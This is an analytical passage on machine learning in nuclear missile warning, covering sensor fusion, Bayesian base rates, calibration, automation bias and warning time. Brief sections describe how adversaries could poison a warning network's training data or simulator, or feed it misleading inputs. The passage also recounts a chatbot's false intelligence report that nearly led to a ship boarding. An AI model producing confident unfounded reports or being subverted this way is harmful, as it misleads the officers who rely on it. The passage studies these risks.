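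Lowering the threshold makes the radar's report weaker confirmation of the satellite's. Noise crosses the lower threshold somewhere in those 1,000 cells on about 63% of scans, compared with about one scan in 1,000 at the original threshold. If the satellite had mistaken a glint for a missile, the radar would probably falsely confirm the missile on its first scan. The crew would have to wait for further scans to expose the mistake, or the radar would have to keep its original threshold for any detection that counts as confirmation.

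### Matching the tracks

Before a program can merge tracks from two sensors, it has to determine which tracks belong to the same object. Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, studied this problem for an interceptor that compares the radar tracks it receives with tracks from its own infrared seeker. An error in the interceptor's estimate of its own position can shift every infrared track by the same amount, so that each one lies nearest to the wrong radar track.

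In one simulation, two sensors each tracked a warhead, its steering module and a spent booster. The three tracks from one sensor can be paired with the three from the other in six ways. When the measured features distinguished the objects poorly and the program had no position data, it gave the correct pairing a probability of one in six at the start and only about one in two after 12 measurements. The simplest way of combining the sensors was only marginally better than one sensor alone. A more integrated design did better when it was given the correct pairing.

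Satellite detections of ten missiles can be paired with ten radar tracks in about 3.6 million ways, though positions rule out most of them. The worst error for a warning crew would be to pair a satellite's false launch detection with a radar track of something harmless, such as a falling rocket body. The merged track would appear to have support from both kinds of sensor, although neither had detected a missile. If the satellite and radar data were on separate displays, the crew might notice that the launch point and the radar track did not match.

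### The value of independence

As in the earlier example, satellites and radars that each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000 agree falsely about once in a million days if their errors are independent. If a classifier that reads both feeds also reports a false attack on one day in 10,000, the chance of false agreement on any day is

P = (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) + 1/10,000 ≈ 1/9,900.

That is once in 27 years, about 100 times as often.

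Sensors can lose their independence even if they do not share a classifier. A satellite alarm could lead to a lower radar threshold, or lead officers who hear of it to read a doubtful track as a missile. If one false satellite alarm in ten caused the radar crew to report an attack, both systems would again falsely report an attack on about one day in 10,000.

A similar error occurs when the same information enters both feeds. Suppose an intelligence report makes an attack seem ten times likelier, and the satellite and radar software each include that increase in their scores. A program that multiplies the two scores will treat the attack as 100 times likelier. Newman and Mitzel therefore require each sensor's software to pass on only what that sensor measured. Maurer and colleagues warn that a program can also produce overconfident estimates if it treats strongly correlated measurements as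 independent.

According to Hayes, US warning centres receive each sensor report over both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Software there deletes the duplicate so that the system does not count one missile as two.

The strongest argument for keeping the sensors separate is that nobody can test a shared program well enough. To show with 95% confidence that a program raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 days (eight years) of recordings without a false alarm. For a limit of one day in a million, they need 3 million days, or about 8,200 years. Two separate programs could each pass the eight-year test, and if their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm on the same day less than once in a million days. Engineers would still have to argue for that independence from the design, because no feasible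 test could measure it directly.

### What Chinese research suggests

The clearest public warning that a nuclear power might weaken this check is Richter and Tom's (2026) analysis of China, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, published on 3 April 2026 in the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*. They accept that China now has both the satellites and the radars it needs to confirm an attack in two ways. But they argue that it probably does not require such confirmation before firing, and that it hopes to control false alarms with technology instead.

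China's 2015 defence white paper called for better early warning and rapid response, and a 2020 military textbook did the same while barely mentioning false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence (AI) found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. More recently, an official at a Rocket Force research academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed down command and control.

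Researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in western China, designed a system that combines several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other military researchers used AI-assisted models to turn measurements from several sensors into one output. Two Chinese analysts wrote in 2022 that AI could help to distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom infer that China may prefer combining the data to waiting for two separate reports. They fear that operators short of time would act on a confident combined result even if they could no longer tell which sensor had produced it.

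Richter and Tom also report evidence that China's policy is not reckless. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. A retired senior colonel warned in 2024 that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would cause more false alarms. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China would automate retaliation. Researchers at the Chinese air force's early-warning academy have studied the sources of false signals in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Three other researchers proposed checking several radar scans before reporting a track.

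Richter and Tom treat cruise missiles and stealth bombers separately. These emit little heat, so satellites may not provide one of the two confirmations. Chinese military writers discuss detecting them mainly as a task for air and missile defence. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably does not intend such detections to trigger a nuclear launch before the weapons land.

The evidence that China lacks a two-sensor rule is thin, because it comes from engineering journals and rules for confirming a nuclear attack are secret nearly everywhere. The US instruction that describes the American rule became public only in redacted form, seven years after it took effect. Inferring warning rules from published research would also give the wrong answer for the United States. Maurer and colleagues, at an American laboratory with close ties to the military, published a design for merging infrared and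 radar data in 2006, although US warning doctrine had relied on two separate sensors since at least the 1980s. Research on identifying warheads is usually done for missile defence, where the natural goal is a single judgement based on the combined data.

Richter and Tom recognise much of this. They write that combining data does not by itself mean that China lacks a two-sensor rule, and that outsiders cannot judge the matter with high confidence. Their conclusion, which says only that the safeguard does not seem to be a strategic priority for China, fits the evidence better than their summary, which says that China "likely lacks" it.

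Combining sensors reduces the effect of noise or an error in any one sensor, and the system can keep working if a sensor fails. In Newman and Mitzel's example, adding the two sensors' readings together gave about a sixth as many false alarms as requiring both sensors to report. A combined verdict would be safer if random noise were the main danger, but the historical false alarms came from glints, test data and a faulty chip, which do not behave like random noise. A country can use the combined data to find faint missiles early and the separate reports to confirm an attack.

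According to Richter and Tom, three things would show that China had kept a separate check: it uses combined verdicts only as advice, it runs separate programs for each kind of sensor, and its leaders discuss false alarms publicly. They found few signs of any of these, though only the last would normally be visible from outside.

### FORGE, the American ground system

The United States is moving towards processing more of its warning data together. Its Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is a ground system for both old and new missile-warning satellites. It consists of a framework of computers and basic software, the programs that process sensor data, a system for commanding the satellites, and relay stations on the ground. Work began with a contract in August 2020. After long delays, the Space Force split the project into smaller pieces in 2023. Breaking Defense's *Space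 Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) gave 2028 as the expected date for a fully working satellite command system.

The framework came into use in April 2024, and by March 2025 it was running at the 2nd, 8th and 11th space warning squadrons (DefenseScoop, 2025). On 23 September 2025 the 11th Squadron accepted the new processing programs for operations at Buckley in Colorado. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an official Space Force article, that FORGE should support the 2nd Squadron's round-the-clock national warning mission by early 2027. The 2nd Squadron could therefore learn from the 11th's experience before its own, more dangerous mission changes over.

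FORGE already processes data from the Space-Based Infrared System and the older Defense Support Program satellites. According to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*, it has also taken in data from a wide-field satellite launched in 2022. Airforce Technology's *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* reports that Kratos is connecting the ground system for the planned medium-orbit satellites to FORGE under a $446.8 million contract.

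Sodders quotes officers who expect FORGE to take in data from the upgraded warning radars and correlate it with satellite detections. That would put both halves of the American two-sensor check in one system. Sodders does not say at which level FORGE would combine the data. The check would remain if FORGE only displayed a radar track beside an infrared one, but if it merged raw measurements into a single report, officers would need another way to get the separate reports.

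Little is public about the algorithms. The programs come from SciTec, a US company that won the work in competitions in 2022 and 2023. SciTec (2025) announced that the programs include image processing, signal detection and "AI/ML throughout the stack", and that they detect more threats, and stealthier ones, sooner and for longer. This is a direct claim that machine learning already runs in an operational American missile-warning system, but it comes from the seller, which names no method and gives no error rates. Space Systems Command, which buys the system, and Space Operations Command, which runs it, announced the same milestone without mentioning AI.

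SciTec says that sensitivity rose dramatically, but lowering the detection threshold would also raise it. Running the old and new programs on the same recordings would show whether the new ones detect more missiles at the same number of false reports. The Space Force can make that comparison but has not published one.

### One supplier on both sides

Running the same software on all the warning radars would make some failures rarer, but a single fault could affect every radar. If each version of the software had a 1% chance per year of a fault that creates false tracks, eight radars running eight different versions would have about an 8% chance each year that at least one showed false tracks. Comparison with neighbouring radars would usually expose the error. If all eight ran the same version, the chance would fall to 1%, but they could all show false tracks at once. Engineers would also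 have only one version to test and repair.

The infrared satellites can expose a fault in the radar software only if their own software is separate, but the radar and satellite programmes are becoming more closely linked. SciTec writes the infrared processing software, and in April 2025 Space Systems Command also gave it a $259 million contract to improve the FORGE framework, which Raytheon's parent company had developed. Both companies now hold contracts to design new electronics and software for the American warning radars. The same Space Force unit, Mission Delta 4, operates the satellites and the radars.

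This evidence does not show that the radar and satellite systems will share detection code, and code for infrared images is of little use on radar echoes. But the systems might share a framework, a message format, a software library or a simulator that produces training data. A fault in any of these could make both systems display the same false attack. Because FORGE processes data centrally, an intruder could also corrupt many feeds from one place, though the Space Force says it designed the framework for security from the start.

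The Space Force also plans for FORGE to take data from new low-orbit satellites, which adds another risk. The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* carried a Bloomberg report on an internal review of the largest low-orbit programme, dated January 2026. The review described software integration problems, a high probability of finding serious defects only in orbit, and possible "cascading failures" in the satellites. Still, a ground system that combines their data should be able to drop a faulty satellite without losing the rest.

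### Keeping the second opinion separate

The simplest protection is to give each kind of sensor its own program, with no access to the other sensor's data. Separate code alone isn't enough, because two networks trained on the same data can share weaknesses, as Czerkawski and colleagues found. Infrared and radar programs learn from different measurements, but engineers who simulate both sets of measurements with one model of an attack could build the same mistaken assumption into each program. Separate teams and simulators would reduce that risk but cost more.

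Officers also need to trace every report to its source. A display could show the infrared and radar results, with the time of each, before any combined score, and indicate whether satellite data had directed the radar's search. Direct feeds let officers trace reports this way in November 1979, helping them establish within about six minutes that no attack was under way. A combined system that replaced those feeds would remove the means officers used to catch the error.

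The most important rule is that a verdict based on combined radar and satellite data may alert a crew but may not count as one of the two confirmations. It could direct the radars, call officers to their posts and explain a doubtful track. The report to the president would still state separately what the satellites and the radars had detected. In Newman and Mitzel's example, 67% of targets are detected when both sensors must report them, compared with 80% when the readings are added. The loss in detection would be smaller for an intercontinental attack, because each sensor would observe each missile many times.

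The rule also adds delay. A combined system might reach high confidence minutes before the radar could report on its own, and a commander in a crisis would be tempted to skip the second step, as US site commanders may already do with the two-action release for theatre warnings. The rule would therefore need to be part of the alert procedure, and crews would have to practise waiting for the radar.

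Combining radar and satellite data doesn't help a country that has only one working kind of sensor, as may often be true of Russia. Better software could make each radar report clearer, but it would not confirm the report.

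## How far a machine's warning can be believed

Officers who receive a report of an attack need to know how likely it is to be true. That depends on the system's accuracy and on the base rate, meaning how often attacks happen. Nuclear attacks are so rare that a very accurate warning system could still be wrong nearly every time it reported one.

### Rare attacks and rare errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a peacetime day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 100 million such days, the system would detect about 99 of 100 real attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

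Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day, *d* the share of attacks that the system detects and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = dp ÷ [dp + f(1 − p)].

| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm is right, if the system errs on one day in 10,000 | Alarm is right, if the system errs on one day in 100,000 |
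|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (peace) | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 (severe crisis) | 91% | 99% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the chance that a peacetime alarm is right from 1% to 9%. In a crisis, an alarm from the original system, with the same sensors and software, is right 91% of the time. Detecting more attacks barely changes these figures. If the original system detected 99.9% of attacks instead of 99%, a peacetime alarm would still be right about 1% of the time.

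In peacetime, then, the main benefit of better software is fewer alarms. Over 50 years the original system would raise about 1.8 false alarms and the improved one about 0.2. The odds would still be ten to one that any alarm from the improved system was false, so an officer would need to check a second sensor. If an independent radar with the same error rates confirmed an alarm from the original system, the chance of an attack would rise from 1% to 99%. If the radar was in a position to detect missiles and found none, the chance would fall to about one in 10,000, which is why empty radar screens were such strong evidence against an attack in the Petrov incident.

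The crisis figure of 91% depends on the estimate that an attack has a one-in-1,000 chance that day, and nobody has data to check it. If officials believe the chance is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, an alarm they think is 91% likely to be true is right only 9% of the time. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because forces hold exercises, launch more missiles and jam one another's sensors. If the system gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm would be right only half the time, even if the chance of attack really were one in 1,000.

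### Learning an attack from simulations

Machine learning could reduce errors most easily where it has many examples to learn from, as it does for theatre missiles. Infrared satellites can record hundreds of launches in a day during a regional war. They also record tests of intercontinental missiles, but governments usually fire those missiles one or a few at a time, from known sites and often after giving notice.

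Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so a deep-learning system, which uses neural networks with many layers, would have to learn about one from artificial data. Anand, Arias and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Preemptive Discussions*, a study of deep learning in early warning written for a network of early-career specialists run by the think tank BASIC. They add that the artificial data might not match what the sensors record in a real attack. A real attack could involve hundreds of plumes at once, jamming, and strikes on the sensors themselves, and a simulator includes only the conditions its designers thought of.

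A network trained on simulated data can also learn to recognise the simulator instead of an attack. If every attack in the training set is simulated and every quiet day is a real recording, the network can score perfectly this way, for example by detecting noise that is too regular. One of the networks in Kwon and Yoon's satellite study did this. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding simulated missiles to real recordings, but the missiles still come from the simulator.

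Anand and colleagues also mention underspecification, which means that the training data do not determine how a network will behave on other kinds of data. Ten networks trained on the same simulated attacks could get the same test score and still disagree about data from a real sensor. Anand and colleagues consider such accidental failures at least as worrying as deliberate attacks. The disagreement can be useful, though, because a crew that sees it knows that the data are unlike those used in training.

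Distribution shift affects the harmless examples too. New satellites have different detectors, solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years, and companies keep introducing new rockets. A network trained during a quiet solar period could raise more false alarms a few years later, even if the missiles have not changed.

### What a stated probability means

A program is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance occur 70% of the time. A neural network's output often looks like such a probability, but it depends on the mix of examples used in training. Engineers have to include far more attacks in that mix than occur in reality, because if only one example in a million were an attack, a network could be right 99.9999% of the time by never reporting one.

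If half of a network's training examples were attacks and it is well calibrated on that mixture, an output of 99.9% means that the data are 999 times as likely with an attack as without one. To get the real chance of an attack, an officer has to multiply the odds that day, as judged before the warning, by 999. If those odds are one in a million in peacetime, the real chance is about 0.1%. If the chance before the warning is one in 1,000 in a crisis, the real chance is 50%. A display that showed "99.9%" in peacetime would therefore overstate the danger about a thousandfold.

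Correcting a classifier's calibration works only if the new data resemble the training data. A classifier with only two classes, "missile" and "no missile", must give them probabilities that add up to 100%, even for an input unlike any in its training data. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that an adversary can make neural networks misidentify false data with high confidence. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days of weather, but a warning centre has no real attacks to check against.

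A warning program could avoid part of the problem by reporting how strongly the data favour an attack and leaving officers to estimate the base rate of attacks. An officer would then see "these data are 999 times as likely with an attack as without one" instead of "99.9%". That ratio would still depend on simulations, which engineers need to estimate how probable the data would be in an attack.

### Openings for an adversary

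An adversary who understood these weaknesses could try to hide an attack by making it look unlike the simulated ones, or to cause false alarms so that crews stop believing the system. Besides crafting misleading inputs, it could corrupt the training data, which security researchers call data poisoning.

Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, a chapter in a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that machine learning is harder to secure than ordinary software because developers cannot inspect learned behaviour as fully as written rules. They expect governments to protect the core of nuclear command systems well and to be slow to put machine learning there. They worry more about the systems around that core, including the simulators that forces use for planning and testing. If a warning network learns from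 a simulator, an intruder who alters the simulator can alter the network's warnings.

Avin and Amadae admit that it is not always easy to trace a path from one compromised system at the edge to an unauthorised launch. An adversary would also struggle to test its methods, because it could not observe how the other side's warning centre responded.

### Three hundred years without an error

Engineers would like to prove that a new system raises false alarms less than once a century. If false alarms occurred at random, once a century on average, the chance of none in *T* years would be exp(−T/100). This chance falls to 5% when *T* is 100 × ln 20, or about 300 years. A test would therefore have to run for 300 years without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one a century. A single false alarm would extend the test to about 474 years. Twenty years without a false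 alarm would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate was below about one in seven years, and a major software update would restart the test.

Engineers can partly replace this impossible test by running a new program on old recordings, or alongside the existing program with the new one's reports hidden from the crew. Thirty years of recordings from eight radars would add up to 240 radar-years. But a solar storm affects many radars at once, so these years are not independent, and older electronics produce different noise from current ones.

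Engineers can also count small errors, such as a false track of one missile, and use their rate to estimate how often the system will falsely report a large attack. This works if large errors have the same causes as small ones. A record of small sensor errors would not have predicted the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, which began inside the computers. Engineers can instead feed the program recorded glints, lunar echoes and corrupted messages to see whether it reports an attack, but these tests cover only causes that somebody has already thought of.

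Avin and Amadae write that programmers can formally prove that some code is free of particular kinds of flaw. Engineers cannot do this for a learned detector, but they could surround it with a few simple rules that they can check, such as one that prevents it from changing the number of missiles another sensor has reported.

Detection is easier to test, at least for single missiles. If a system detected 299 test launches in a row, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of such launches. That would be only weak evidence of how well it would handle hundreds of missiles at once under jamming.

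In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control, and expected cautious government offices to adopt it late. In 2025 SciTec claimed that machine learning already ran throughout its missile-warning software, which suggests that adoption came sooner than they expected, although people still review the reports. Horowitz and colleagues also expected the governments most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate to accept the most risk. Those governments may be the least willing to wait for long tests.

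### How people treat a machine's advice

Crews can correct a program's errors only if they judge its reports well. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its record justifies, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice when it deserves trust. Both have contributed to deaths in war. In 2003 failures in the automatic tracking and identification systems of American Patriot air-defence batteries, whose crews had become used to leaving the automatic settings on, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By one account, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn repeat, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

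*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how readily people follow such advice. It involved 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Russia, China and the United States. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

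In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation.

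In Horowitz and Kahn's study, how often participants changed their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and how often they had used it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle to people with a little knowledge overestimating what they understand. After AI advice, participants who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, and those who had got none right switched more than 25% of the time. Being told that the adviser had been extensively tested made people more likely to switch, but for AI advice this was mainly true of those who already trusted AI.

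The curve is less certain at its upper end because few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching also measures reliance rather than error, since some of the advice was right. The factors that Horowitz and Kahn measured together explained only about 2% of the variation in who switched, so teaching crews about AI might change their behaviour only slightly.

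A second experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are shares of all trials, including those with good advice. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for skill, age and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

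Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the table contains 516 trials, close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, which would be about 524 if 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and received advice in four rounds out of nine.

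The results for wrong advice are encouraging, but with reservations. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. They switched answers almost twice as often when the adviser had extensive testing as when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI explain the difference between the groups, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

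Neither experiment tested warning crews, who cannot compare a missile with a picture guide and may wait years for a serious alarm. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In missile warning, such an error would mean overlooking a real attack because the software had not reported it.

A more reliable machine can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a warning system erred once in 274 years, as in the improved example above, probably nobody on duty would ever have seen it make a mistake.

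The best available description of the crews comes from practitioners, not from an experiment. Frank Nuño, a US Navy officer who had flown on nuclear command aircraft, and Vaughn Standley, a specialist in detecting nuclear explosions, write in *Bolt Out of the Blue*, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, that many people on watch do not believe in a surprise attack. Planners script large exercises months ahead, usually with a crisis that builds slowly. Crews also practise without notice on real launches, but often treat this as a daily requirement to complete.

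Nuño and Standley fear that such crews will look for harmless explanations, as officers did when a radar detected Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in 1941. Earlier false alarms, including any that an enemy caused deliberately, would make them slower to act. Their doubt is partly justified, since nearly every alarm on a quiet day is false. In a crisis, however, both doubting and trusting an alarm can be dangerous, and a crew trained mostly on scripted crises may too readily believe an alarm that fits the script.

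### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to stop a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed that an analyst had used AI to produce the report and that it was false.

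Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about information from a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed teams were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

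The story rests on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

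The incident shows how a machine's mistake can seem more reliable as people pass it on. Commanders received a document in a familiar format and trusted it because nothing in it revealed how the analyst had reached the conclusion. They had time to question it before anyone boarded the ship, whereas a warning crew with a missile in flight would have only minutes. The incident does not indicate how often warning software would err, because a chatbot reading a manifest is very different from a detector processing radar echoes.

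### Fewer errors for tired crews

Anand and colleagues also argue that a deep network, by processing large amounts of data quickly, could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks and give leaders more time to consider a real alarm. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and that rule-based programs have worked in nuclear operations for decades. People watching for an event that never comes can also get tired or bored and make mistakes.

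Suppose a centre receives 2,600 indications a year, roughly the American average around 1980, and its officers wrongly treat one in 1,000 as a possible attack, or 2.6 a year. If a program correctly explained 90% of the indications before they reached an officer, 260 would remain. These would be the hardest, so officers might misjudge one in 200, or 1.3 a year. The program would remove nine-tenths of the officers' cases but only halve their mistakes. Officers might do better if they used the time saved to examine each remaining case more closely.

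Using machine learning to identify harmless indications avoids some of the problems with training data. Armed forces have records of thousands of these indications, so engineers can train a program to recognise glints, aurora and falling debris without simulating a nuclear war. They can't test as easily whether it would mistake a real missile for one of these. The program should therefore keep the indication and record its explanation, so that an officer can reopen the case.

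### An algorithm that argues the alarm is false

Jaganath Sankaran, a specialist in missile defence and nuclear weapons, makes a more ambitious proposal in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, published by War on the Rocks. He distinguishes two kinds of stress on the people who would decide on nuclear retaliation. One comes from too much information and too little time, and decades of automation have already reduced it. The other comes from the fear of killing millions of people by mistake. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

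Sankaran wants an algorithm that could generate the argument that no attack is happening when everyone else fears one. It would examine the alarm from several perspectives, not only the technical one. He models it mainly on Petrov, but also on Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general who recommended against raising American readiness when Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise in 1983. Perroots is a weaker example because the Soviet alert was apparently real, whereas the algorithm would have to expose false information.

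Sankaran does not specify how the algorithm would work, but it could use Bayes' rule. It would look for the harmless cause that best explained the data, such as sunlight, a software test or an announced launch, and compare that explanation with an attack. Suppose the crisis alarm that was right 91% of the time sounds, and the algorithm finds that the Sun, the clouds and the satellite are lined up in a way that occurs 1% of the time but accompanies half of all false alarms. If an attack is no more likely at such moments than at others, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 50, and its probability falls from 91% to 17%.

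An algorithm's argument that an alarm is false counts as evidence only if the argument would be weaker during a real attack. Language models pose a particular danger of being equally persuasive whether or not the attack is real, since the best-rated explanations in Liu and colleagues' spacecraft tests did not come with the most accurate threat assessments. Engineers could test the algorithm on thousands of false indications that actually occurred, but they would have to simulate the attacks.

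Nuño and Standley's concerns amount to a serious objection to an algorithm designed to argue against every alarm. The crews they describe already tend to explain warnings away, and the algorithm would reinforce that habit. An enemy might also supply the harmless explanation, as in their example of one that persuades American operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite.

They also warn against too much emphasis on avoiding false alarms, using the example of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Software that reports an explosion only when several sensors agree will miss more real ones. If three sensors each detect 90% of explosions independently, at least one will detect 99.9% of them, two or more will detect 97%, and all three will detect 73%. Letting an alarm go forward only if the algorithm also detected an attack would be like adding another sensor that had to agree.

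The algorithm would be safer as an adviser whose claims the crew could check. If it attributed an alarm to sunlight, it would also have to predict that the radars would detect nothing when real missiles would have risen above the horizon. The crew would know within minutes whether that was right. If the alarm suggested a launch from a submarine close to the coast, the crew might not have time to wait.

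## Warning time and the decision to launch

Software that processes a warning faster may give leaders more time to decide, depending on which step it shortens and what military planners do with the minutes saved.

### Where the minutes go

Blair's timetable covers the first half of a missile's flight. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues write in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that US planners allow at least five minutes at the end of the sequence to carry out a launch order. The table combines the two, assuming flight times of 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 15 for one fired by a submarine. The submarine column also assumes that the staff work takes as long as it does for a land-based missile.

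| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile | Could machine learning shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the engine plume | By minute 1 | By minute 1 | By seconds at most |
| Crews assess the report | Minutes 1 to 4 | Minutes 1 to 4 | Yes, perhaps by a minute or two |
| Officers notify the president and gather advisers | Minutes 4 to 9 | Minutes 4 to 9 | Hardly, because people have to be found and connected |
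| Radar first detects the missile | Minutes 10 to 15 | Within a few minutes, if a radar is close enough | Not while the missile is below the horizon |
| President hears the options and decides | Minutes 9 to 25 | Minutes 9 to 10 | Software could prepare the options, but a person has to weigh them |
| Orders go out and missiles launch | Minutes 25 to 30 | Minutes 10 to 15 | Very little, because crews must check the order and the missiles need time to fire |

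If *F* is the flight time, *W* the time until the president and advisers have a warning they can act on, and *L* the time needed to launch, the time left to decide is

D = F − W − L.

With *W* at nine minutes and *L* at five, the president has 16 minutes in a land-based attack and one minute in a submarine attack. A president who insisted on radar confirmation of a land-based attack would have 10 to 15 minutes. In a submarine attack, radar confirmation might add no delay. A missile fired 1,500 km from a radar rises above the radar's horizon at a height of about 180 km, which it would reach within a few minutes.

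If machine learning cut the crews' assessment from three minutes to one, and the conference started two minutes earlier, the time to decide would rise from 16 minutes to 18 in the land-based case and from one minute to three in the submarine case. The extra time would matter far more in the submarine case. At minute two, though, the engines of an intercontinental missile are still burning, so officers could tell the president that a missile had been launched but not yet where it would land.

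### Earlier detection, faster processing and more time

Satellites already detect a missile within about a minute of launch, so even a perfect program could gain less than a minute. A radar might gain more. If it could detect a warhead moving at 7 km a second from 3,600 km away instead of 3,000 km, it would do so about 85 seconds sooner. However, a warhead 3,600 km away is below the radar's horizon unless it is at least 1,170 km up, which is close to the top of a typical intercontinental missile's arc. For most of the flight, the Earth's curvature limits detection, so a more sensitive detector would not help.

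Faster processing shortens the time between the first signal and the crew's report. Machine learning can help most here, but it can save no more than about three minutes.

Faster warning software gives leaders more time to decide only if nobody else uses the time it saves. In a fictional scenario from Falcone and colleagues, a sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. If new software did most of his work in 30 seconds, his commander could give him the remaining 90 seconds to check the result, or could cut the limit to 30 seconds and pass the warning up sooner. Planners might then use the time saved to add options to the briefing or to give the missile crews a larger margin. An opponent can also cancel the gain by moving its submarines closer or fielding faster missiles.

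### A longer decision or a new option

Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, that better warning is stabilising. She expects a model's speed to give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control at the US State Department and on technology at the White House, says that AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and detection.

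Better sensors can also weaken the case for riskier launch arrangements. A government that doubts it would detect an attack in time might build a machine to launch its weapons, or let junior officers launch them on their own authority.

Critics reply that trusted warning makes launch on warning attractive to states that had not previously relied on it. The formula above shows how this could happen. Suppose a country needs 12 minutes to give its leaders a usable warning and 20 minutes to launch its missiles. Against a 30-minute attack, *D* is −2. Its leaders cannot launch on warning, so they must plan to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards, with hours or days to find out what happened. If better sensors and software cut the warning time to five minutes, *D* becomes +5, and the leaders have five minutes to decide whether to launch before the warheads land.

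The leaders could still choose to wait, and defenders of the American option to launch promptly say the same about a US president. Falcone and colleagues answer that the option creates pressure to launch. A president who knows the silos may soon be destroyed, and who expects to be blamed for indecision, has a reason to trust the warning. Better software would make that pressure harder to resist, because the president would have fewer reasons to doubt the warning.

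### China's early-warning counterstrike

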